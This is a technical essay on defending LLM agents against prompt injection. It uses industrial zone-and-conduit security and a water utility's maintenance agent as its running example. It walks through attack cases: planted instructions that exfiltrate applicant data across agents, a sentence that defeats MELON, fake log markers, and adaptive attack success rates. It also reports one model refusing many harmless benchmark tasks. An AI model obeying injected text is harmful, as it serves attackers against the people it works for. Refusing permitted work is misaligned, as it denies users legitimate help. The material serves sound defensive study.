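| Exchange | Program that runs the tool calls, the values it holds, its rules | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Action | Ordering, work-order and outgoing email tools, with their credentials | 3 | 3 | 2 |
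| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every zone also gets a 2 for restricted data flow, so that its borders block by default.

The reading zone has only a 1 for integrity because the utility cannot make a model reliably withstand a paragraph hidden in an email, an attack that takes only simple means (level 2 on the scale). The utility therefore assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the reader, and it limits what the reader can do when that happens. The detailed risk assessment can then count the spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the engineer's approval as existing defences of the action zone.

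The conduits determine how much a fooled reader can do:

| Conduit | Permitted data |
|---|---|
| Planning to exchange | A plan in a restricted programming language that uses only listed tools |
| Exchange to reading | A question from the plan, a reference to a document, and the format of the answer |
| Reading to exchange | A date, a whole number, a part number from the utility's catalogue, or one of a few fixed answers |
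| Exchange to action | One tool call at a time, with the origin of each value |
| Action to exchange | An order or work-order number and a status code |
| Exchange to memory, and back | Values with a record of their origin |
| Exchange to the engineer's screen | The answer and a link to its source |

No conduit leads back to the planning zone.

These borders also let the utility apply SR 5.3, the ban on outside email, inside the agent. Only the reading zone needs an exemption, because the zones that plan and act don't need messages from strangers.

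### From Willison's two models to CaMeL

Simon Willison proposed the split between planner and reader in April 2023 and called it the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague. A privileged model decides to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result, without seeing the notes itself. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary but cannot add a recipient.

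Willison's pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the engineer asks the agent to order whatever the supplier recommends, the reader extracts a part number and a quantity from an email, and whoever wrote that email controls both.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, keeps the two models and adds a check on the values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works before extending it:

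1. The planner receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables that the planner never sees.
3. Where the plan needs a fact from a text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which returns the fact in a structured form.
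4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that looks at the tool, the values and their records. The policy returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.

When the engineer asks about the seal for pump 4, the plan might be:

```
email = search_mailbox("pump 4 seal")
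date  = ask_reader("When will the seal arrive?", email, Date)
show_engineer(date)
```

The hidden paragraph about recalled seals reaches only the reader, which the program calls in its second line. Even if the paragraph misleads the reader, the reader can return only a date, and the program has no line that places an order. The attacker can still make the reader return a false date, so that the engineer expects the seal on the wrong day.

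When a plan does include an order, policies can restrict where its details come from. The utility could require the supplier's name to come from its own approved list, but let an email set the quantity, up to ten.

The planner has to write its program before any tool has returned anything, so it needs a description in advance of what each tool will return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output to every tool in their tests. This work resembles documenting a plant's conduits. The plans also have to stay simple, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that they may not define their own functions.

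Even with a fixed plan, an outsider can influence which actions the agent takes. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to file a work order if the supplier confirms a recall, and otherwise to do nothing. The planner writes both branches, and the supplier's email determines which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They accept it because the email can only select an action already in the plan, but in a plan for pump 4, that action could be shutting the pump down.

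### How labels follow the data

The utility put all its stock data in the reading zone, although some figures came from its own staff's counts and the rest from suppliers' delivery notes. All data in a zone is treated alike, whereas labels can distinguish individual entries. CaMeL's records are labels of this kind, and FIDES, which researchers at Microsoft presented in 2025, is designed entirely around them.

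In FIDES, every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain. The integrity label is simply "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it:

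readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the engineer and supplier A may read one quotation, and the engineer and supplier B may read another, only the engineer may read a text that draws on both. This blocks the attack that uses a hidden paragraph to get the agent to include other suppliers' prices in its reply.

The planner's context also has a label, which behaves like Biba's low-water mark. Reading one untrusted email lowers the label, and the policy then blocks the ordering tool. FIDES avoids the lockout that Biba disliked by storing the email as a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool without reading the email, so its context stays trusted. It chooses each step after seeing the trusted parts of the previous result, whereas CaMeL's planner has to fix the whole plan at the start.

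If the planner needs to know what an email says before it can choose an action, it can open the variable and accept the lower label, or have a quarantined model answer in a fixed format. FIDES includes the format in the label because a narrower answer gives an attacker less room to influence the planner. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three, while free text has no such limit. A policy may therefore let an untrusted "yes" influence an order but block an untrusted sentence. This explicit decision to let less trusted data influence a more trusted action is called an endorsement, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from supplying a false "yes".

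The labels track data that the agent copies or combines, but not everything an observer could infer. If the agent emails a supplier only when stock runs low, the supplier learns that stock is low, whatever the email says. Costa and colleagues left this gap open because closing it would block almost every outgoing action after the agent has read something confidential.

### When one agent calls another

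Many companies now divide work among several agents, with an orchestrator giving tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if each agent runs CaMeL.

Researchers connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the planted text correctly, as a variable that their planners never saw. But the orchestrator then inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and emailed the data to the outside address.

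Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to the next. They also prove that in any system with two or more agents, if users can ask for any combination of tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change the system's actions. The reader's summary would reach the maintenance agent's actuator in the same way.

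The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two separate channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries variables that the planner does not read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. In IEC 62443 terms, multi-CaMeL replaces one conduit with two because instructions and data have different security requirements.

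### What the experiments found

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tools. It has 97 harmless tasks, and some of the data that the tools return contains attackers' instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator and called the result MultiAgentDojo. They made 949 attack attempts for each model and each design. To measure usefulness alone, they also ran 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for industrial maintenance. In one task, the agents must identify which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor.

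| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed, without → with | AssetOpsBench tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% → 52.6% | 88.4% → 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% → 66.0% | 87.5% → 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% → 24.7% | 81.2% → 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% → 26.8% | 75.9% → 50.9% |
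| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% → 7.2% | 64.3% → 26.8% |

The completion figures come from runs without attacks. Claude Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Running CaMeL on each agent, with no protection between agents, reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of them.

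Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for these attacks could be as high as 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any separation, so the experiment cannot show that CaMeL made that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this resistance as immunity, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested. The case for separation with the newest models therefore depends mainly on the design, because the plan exists before any model reads the attacker's text and new wording cannot add a step to it.

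The tests also ran without any policies on the values. They measured whether an attacker could change the agents' actions, so they did not cover attacks that change only a value, such as an account number or a quantity.

FIDES has been tested with policies, though on older models. Costa and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and, after checking the results by hand, none on FIDES with its policies switched on. Averaged over the four kinds of tool, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. Adding the policies cut that to 42%, because each untrusted result blocked later actions. FIDES completed 50% under the same policies. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

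Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. The water utility would have to work out for itself where an attack could appear in its mailbox, manuals and stock records, and an attacker would look for any place it had missed.

### The interpreter as a guard

CaMeL's interpreter performs many of a guard's functions. It runs outside the models, handles every tool call in the plan, and can block a call based on where a value came from.

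But a navy's guard applies long-established rules to messages in a known format, while the interpreter runs a program that a model wrote seconds earlier. The interpreter's owner has reviewed the policies but not the program. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking each plan against written rules before any tool runs. The utility could use such a check to reject every plan that stops a pump without first asking an engineer. A policy enforced at the tool call would also catch the mistake, but perhaps only after the agent had carried out half the plan.

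A guard also has independent filters, but CaMeL relies on one interpreter, which has a known flaw. Suppose a plan sets "stop the pump" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email reports a recall. If the email reports no recall, the value stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with finding this flaw and acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it.

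A guard must also be impossible to bypass. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises today's tools for controlling agents because they often run in the same process as the agent. Some inspect only the request to a tool, so a program that the tool starts may do more than the request mentioned. The utility could reduce this risk by running the exchange and action zones on a separate machine and keeping the ordering credential there. Code that got around the interpreter would then not have the credential.

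### The tool gateway as a conduit

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Microsoft has released a gateway, described in its *Information-flow control*, that adds labels to this traffic. For each tool, the owner specifies the structure of the results, writes a function that works out their labels, and writes or chooses a policy. An IEC 62443 specification includes similar information about a conduit.

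The pumping station and the gateway are less alike in the traffic they allow. The station accepts only its 24 numbers, while the gateway can pass a whole email with a label attached. The label records where the email came from but does not make the text safe for a model to read.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, worked with Microsoft to label the data that its MCP server returns. Files from private projects count as trusted, but private data is not always trustworthy. Outsiders cannot read the utility's mailbox, for example, but anyone can send a message to it.

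### Zones that last one task

The pumping station's zones may stay the same for ten years, while an agent's planning zone might exist for only forty seconds, until the engineer has an answer.

Discarding or resetting a component after each use has security benefits. GitHub runs the agents in its Agentic Workflows service in temporary sandboxes, so nothing persists there after a run, according to InfoQ (2026). Guards reset their complicated filters between sessions for the same reason.

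But Part 3-2 requires responsible managers to approve the zones, and managers can't approve new ones every forty seconds. They would instead have to approve a template that specifies the types of zone, the conduits between them and the target levels. The software would then create each task's zones from the template.

A task's effects can also outlast its zones. Zhou and Zhang warn that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval, and that an agent working for another agent may keep working after the plan has changed. If the engineer cancels the job on pump 4, the utility also has to cancel any waiting orders. Unlike a plant's zones, the agent's may no longer exist to receive the cancellation, so the ordering system itself should check that the approval still holds.

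### One model in two zones

Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model as planner and reader throughout their benchmark tests. This does not by itself breach the division, because a language model does not normally change while it is in use. Text it reads in one call cannot affect another call unless the surrounding software carries something across. Two plant zones can likewise contain the same type of controller.

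The two zones share the model's weaknesses and usually the provider's computers. If the utility strictly applied level 2's physical separation requirement inside its agent, two calls to the same cloud service would not meet it. The utility would need to use separate equipment or justify a compensating measure.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system closer to a plant's physical zones. Omega uses processor features to separate agents from the software that enforces the rules, although the agents share one model service. Bodea and colleagues considered giving each agent its own protected virtual machine, but starting one took about 18 seconds, nearly half the length of a 40-second task.

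### Memory as a USB stick

Data can also pass from one task to the next through memory, much as malware crossed the air gap at Natanz. An agent might read a supplier's email one day and save a note about the recalled seals. The next day, an agent starting with a clean context could read that note, treat it as its own knowledge and order forty kits.

GitHub calls a version of this "cache poisoning". An agent with low integrity writes to a shared store, and a later run with higher integrity uses the data without checking where it came from. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* classes this as a violation of the Bell-LaPadula model, but that model allows writing upwards, which the Biba model forbids.

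Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its original labels. A later planner receives only a description, such as "details of the Acme invoice". The plan can use the invoice, but the invoice's account number keeps its untrusted label, so the policy can block a payment to that account. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on sequences of AgentDojo tasks that depend on earlier results, and 0.2% of the attacks succeeded. When the agent needed a stored result and one was available, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time. But the label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

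Chat history needs the same treatment as memory. If the software adds yesterday's answers to the planner's context, any supplier's words in those answers are added too. The utility's conduits prevent this because they carry nothing back to the planning zone, but this also means the engineer can't ask a follow-up question such as "and the other one?".

### What products enforced by late 2026

No widely used agent product appears to have enforced the full division by default in late 2026. Parts of it were available.

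Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls the feature experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once on, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, whereas a guard blocks whatever its rules do not mention. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has experimental label checks, but they cover only some tools, and users must turn on a hidden setting to use them.

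GitHub's Agentic Workflows came closer to protection by default. The service runs agents in a strict security mode unless the owner changes it, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) includes among its principles that agents should hold no secrets and that the system should vet everything they write. This puts a firm border around the action zone. Project owners can also filter what an agent reads by how much they trust the author of the text. But GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that an agent that sorts bug reports needs to read what the community writes. Such an agent still both reads outsiders' text and chooses what to do about it.

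Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that in July Noma Security used a public bug report to steer such an agent, which could read private projects and post public comments.

Anthropic moved away from relying on users to approve each action by its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic now stresses limiting the damage an agent can do, for instance by controlling its environment. For the maintenance agent, this approach would strengthen the outer boundary but would not separate the supplier's email from the planner.

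The utility could build most of its five zones with Microsoft's framework, but it would have to write the labels and policies itself. It would also have to restrict the reader's answers to dates, numbers and fixed choices, which Microsoft describes as a direction for future work.

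## What can a guard check when the message is free text?

The utility's conduits let the reader return only a date, a number, a part number or a fixed answer. But an engineer may want to know why a batch of seals failed, or what the supplier advises in the meantime, and the answer usually takes a few sentences. If the utility adds a text field to the conduit, it needs a way to check those sentences before a model with powers reads them.

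### Honest and hostile text can be identical

A guard that transforms content preserves its meaning, including any injected instruction. A faithful French translation or three-sentence summary of the supplier's email would still contain the order for forty replacement kits.

A schema doesn't help much either. It can require that a field contain only text, with at most 500 characters and no links. A message saying that the manufacturer has recalled these seals and that replacement kits must be installed before anyone restarts the pump would fit that schema. The schema has no way to require that the text be harmless to a language model.

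Even a cleverer check has no basis for treating two identically worded emails differently if it looks only at the text. Suppose the manufacturer sends this exact email after a real recall, and a thief sends it as an attack. Blocking both would make the utility miss a safety warning, while passing both would let the attack in. To distinguish them, the check needs information from outside the text about who wrote it and whether it is true.

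Many injections are cruder than this, but a guard can't block everything that reads like an instruction, because some legitimate messages contain instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, gives the example of a message that tells the user to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that ignored the message could not finish the job. Pump manuals are a harder case because they consist largely of instructions.

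### Eight bits or three thousand

Suppose the reader may return only one of 8 part codes, a quantity from 1 to 16 and a flag for urgent orders. That allows

8 × 16 × 2 = 256 = 2⁸

different messages, so each carries at most 8 bits. A summary of 500 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters of basic English text, can carry up to

500 × log₂(95) ≈ 3,285 bits.

The number of possible summaries has 989 digits.

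The utility can review all 256 short messages before the agent runs. An engineer who spent a minute on each would finish in a little over four hours and would repeat the work only if the format, a price or a limit changed. If a kit costs £450 and the agent may spend £2,000 per order, the engineer would rule out any message ordering more than four.

When a format allows too many messages to read one by one, the guard needs rules instead of a list. Adding a delivery date within the next year, for example, gives 93,440 possible messages, but a rule such as "no order above £2,000" still applies to all of them. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for the summaries, because nobody can predict which of them would lead a model to act.

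The bit count is an upper limit on how much an attacker can communicate, but it is a poor measure of the harm a message can do. The pumping station's 236-bit demand forecast can only misstate quantities of water, while a single bit that controls whether a pump stops can do more damage. An attacker who has fooled the reader can also choose any permitted message, and would probably choose the most expensive order and mark it urgent.

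*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts a temporary branch of the conversation when an agent needs to look at an untrusted page. The branch must return its answer in a format that the main agent fixed beforehand, which may include yes-or-no values, bounded whole numbers and choices from a closed list, but no free text. The designers state that this limits the shape and size of the answer but does not make it true, so the answer stays untrusted unless the owner has explicitly decided otherwise. They recorded no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs, but the runs repeated only 44 task designs, and the designers have ties to a vendor.

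A fixed set of answers can also fail because the model misreads the evidence before it chooses. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines models that help security staff by reading computer logs. The attacks included a fake marker for the end of the log, followed by a verdict that everything was harmless. Restricting the model to set answers made these attacks much less successful but did not stop them, because the model still sometimes picked a reassuring answer. When the model wrote free summaries, it usually left the attack out or played it down rather than declaring the malicious log harmless, so a guard that searched the summary for a false verdict would rarely have found one.

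### Rewriting the text

Some developers have another model paraphrase untrusted text before the agent reads it. This can weaken attacks that depend on exact wording, such as fake system messages or strings of odd characters. According to *PARSE* (2026), paraphrasing works well on benchmark injections with distinctive phrasing, but it also rewrites legitimate language that carries authority. In a manual, a paraphrase might turn "must" into "should". The paraphrasing model also reads the hostile text, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that it can be attacked by injection too.

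Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing in *INFUSE*. They gave agents long software tasks and planted instructions in files, program output and other places an agent would look. To compare defences, they chose tasks on which attacks succeeded unusually often, 58.2% of the time without protection. Paraphrasing lowered the rate by an average of 16.3 percentage points, to about 42%, but it made attacks slightly more successful for two of the five models.

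A plain warning in the prompt not to follow embedded instructions worked much better and cut the rate to 14.3%. But the attacks in this comparison were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows about the warning can word an attack to get around it.

### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that estimates whether a text contains an injection. Detectors can appear very accurate when tested on a fixed collection of attacks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small, fast models on 150 attacks and 150 harmless messages. Three of them caught 96% to 99% of the attacks when their thresholds were set to allow false alarms on 1% of the harmless messages.

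Real web pages are harder to check. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the AI search company Perplexity, collected injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered and paired each attacked page with a clean copy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general models they tested, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small detector trained on the page pairs did better, wrongly flagging 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the format it read them in.

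Even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 emails to the water utility contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 7% of harmless emails. In 1,000 emails, it would probably catch the attack but would also flag about 70 harmless ones. If the guard blocked every flagged email, the utility would lose about 70 genuine messages. If the guard sent them to an employee instead, the employee would have to read about 70 false alarms for each real attack.

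Technical mail may be especially prone to false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that harmless technical instructions made up 30% of one detector's false alarms, the largest group, followed by harmless discussion of security. The detector also missed attacks that looked like ordinary meeting confirmations.

The attacks that detectors miss work about as often as the ones they catch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tried real injections on two target models and compared those that two production detectors had caught with those they had missed. Between 39% and 44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones.

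A model may also follow an injection that it can recognise. Chen and colleagues had the same models first classify pages and then, in a separate run, carry out a user's task on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the model had flagged the page as an attack in the other run. These cases include some mild ones, because the researchers counted partial compliance as following. Still, an owner who wants detection should run it as a separate step, since an agent carrying out a task may follow text that it would have flagged.

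The software around a detector can fail too. In one test in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the software treated unfinished answers from the detector as "harmless", and hostile texts tended to produce unfinished answers, so the detection rate fell to 55%. The Australian rules for guards would have required the software to block those messages.

### Attackers who learn from failure

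Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks measures how well it works against attackers who have never seen it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. In the automated attacks, a program wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write the next attempt. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

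In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them nearly every time. Four of the defences were injection detectors. Three of these failed almost completely, and the fourth failed more than half the time. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem. In every scenario, at least one human participant succeeded.

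Many of the winning texts did not look like attacks. One told the agent that a new company policy required it to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. Office workers routinely send legitimate messages that make even less sense, and a detector strict enough to catch this one would flag many of them.

Attackers also got around defences that rely on a hidden test. MELON, one of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted data. An attacker who knew the design added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising to skip the earlier instructions. The agent then followed the attack in the first run and ignored it in the second.

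In the automated tests of the detectors, the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A real attacker would often get less feedback. A guard that followed the Australian rule to operate opaquely would withhold the score, and someone emailing the utility would see at most a reply or an order. But attackers can download several of these detectors and test attacks on their own copies, which they could hardly do with a navy's custom-built guard.

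*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar results. Defences that did well on fixed tests let up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues started with injections from real websites and had a program revise each one up to 64 times, using the target agent's responses. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a setting. These are the closest to a false order at the water utility.

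| Agent's model | Original text | After revision | After revision, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The differences between models are large, so choosing a resistant one is worthwhile. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested only with fixed injections, so they may do better than any row here. But even in the best result in the last column, the attacker succeeded in about one in 13 tasks. A successful attack can also be hard to notice. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector in front of it, the agent still finished the user's own task in 182 of the 194 cases where the attacker changed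 something.

One check on text did hold up against a persistent attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. Ordinary code that inspected each response before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This code had an easier job than an injection detector because it only had to look for known secrets. The utility could use the same method to stop the agent from emailing one supplier's listed prices to another, though a simple version might miss a price spelled out in words.

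### Do several filters fail together?

Guards use several filters, which US rules require to be independent. A utility might try to follow that rule by putting two detectors in series or by adding a language model as a judge. The judge can see more than a detector does, such as the engineer's request and the agent's proposed action. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) objects that an attacker who can trick the agent's model may also be able to trick the judge. Owners also tend to choose a small, fast model as the judge, and it may miss an injection disguised as a puzzle that the agent's larger model can easily solve.

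How much a second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each filter misses one attack in 100 and the correlation between their misses is 0.21, the pair misses about one in 460. That is still clearly better than one filter, but about 22 times the miss rate of two independent filters.

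The 0.21 comes from a study of language models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found this average correlation between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. These judges did general evaluation work, and injection detectors could be more or less correlated.

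Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same basic architecture, but also when they are more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of judge, some from different vendors, and found that they made mistakes in the same places. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models cannot show whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

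Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two older, small models, though against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from a model. The safeguards often failed together, mostly because some forbidden answers were easy to get past almost any of them. One safeguard, a separate guard model, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%, but a second method of attack still succeeded 19% of the time. Wherever the researchers could measure the difference, estimates based on testing each safeguard alone were too optimistic. An owner who combines filters therefore has to test them together to find out how well they resist attacks.

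Filters that depend on different properties should do better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining different mechanisms, and notes that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use facts the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. A detector and a spending limit are one such combination. Rewording an email may get it past the detector, but it does not change the price of forty kits, which the spending limit checks.

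A filter's position also matters. A detector on the utility's mailbox does not check the summary the reader writes afterwards. In the tests in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections carried in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and filters at the outer edge could not inspect them. The utility would have to check the reader's output at the conduit, even after scanning the email.

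### People as the last check

The remaining option is to ask a person. Guard owners do this for irregular exports, and most agent products do it for risky actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that failures of human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Because these are reports of damage, they cannot show how often reviewers stop an attack.

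This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of its coding agent's requests, though most of those requests were probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against interpreting repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a product widens an agent's permissions after fifty approvals, it may be doing so because the user was tired.

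Better approval prompts would help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user wanted, tying the approval to one exact action, showing the combined consequence of the agent's steps, and keeping claims checkable. For pump 4, the screen would show the engineer that the original request was for a delivery date. It would also show that the agent wants to take the pump out of service today, which leaves three pumps for the evening peak, and that the reason comes from an outside email, with a link. Kravchenko and colleagues use software to restrict each approval to a single tool call with its exact details, and the agent cannot reuse the approval.

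A genuine recall notice and a forged one can be identical, so an engineer who looks only at the email may be as unable as a detector to tell them apart. But the engineer can phone the manufacturer at a number that did not come from the email. The call takes perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable before deciding to stop a pump but impractical to repeat for seventy false alarms.

Fixed formats let the utility use people's attention better. An engineer can review the 256 possible orders once, without hurry and with the price list available, while each free-text summary needs a new decision.

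### How much is a leaky filter worth?

There is a good case for using detectors anyway. Most attackers don't run 64 rounds of revision. The original injections that Chen and colleagues took from real websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, and their detector blocked almost 95% of the pages that contained them. Against the adaptive attacker on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the detector raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. It lowered the attacker's success rate from 79% to 60% after eight attempts, but only from 94% to 84% after 64.

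The experiment also put the defender at a disadvantage, because the software reset the agent after every attempt and nobody reacted to the alarms. A utility that received eight flagged emails from one supplier's address could block it and warn the supplier that someone might have taken over its mailbox.

Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. Kravchenko and colleagues left the AgentDojo benchmark out of their evaluation partly because the newest models resist its injections without help. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5, on which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been about 99%, so some targets evidently resisted every attempt.

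And governments themselves accept imperfect guards: agencies still move complex documents between networks, despite the hidden channels that the Australian Signals Directorate warns about.

These points justify installing a detector, but not giving the agent more power because it has one. An attacker can send seventeen emails with almost no effort. The comparison with document guards is also imperfect, because an attacker needs malware or an accomplice inside a classified network before using a hidden channel out of it, whereas a single injected email that passes the detector can start the whole attack. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks but limited, and Red Hat compares them to the firewalls that companies place in front of badly written websites, which catch known attacks but do not fix the underlying fault.

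*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates attacks on an agent protected by detectors and by strict rules enforced outside the model. With the rules in place, adding detectors cut the success rate of a single disguised injection to 0.3%. When the simulated attacker controlled the model completely, 23.1% of attacks succeeded with or without the detectors. The rules limited the damage to 0.69 on a scale of 10, compared with 10 for no defence. The detectors also lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by 4.5%. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but an attacker who already controls the model doesn't need to get an email past a detector. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the enforced limits on an agent's powers determine how far a missed instruction can spread.

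### When prose has to cross

Some tasks still need free text, and the safest design depends on who or what will read it.

If only the engineer needs the text, a CaMeL-style interpreter can bypass the planner and show the reader's summary directly on the engineer's screen, marked as coming from outside. The attacker can still mislead the engineer but cannot reach the ordering tool. Plants that keep email out of their control systems, as SR 5.3 allows, rely on people in much the same way.

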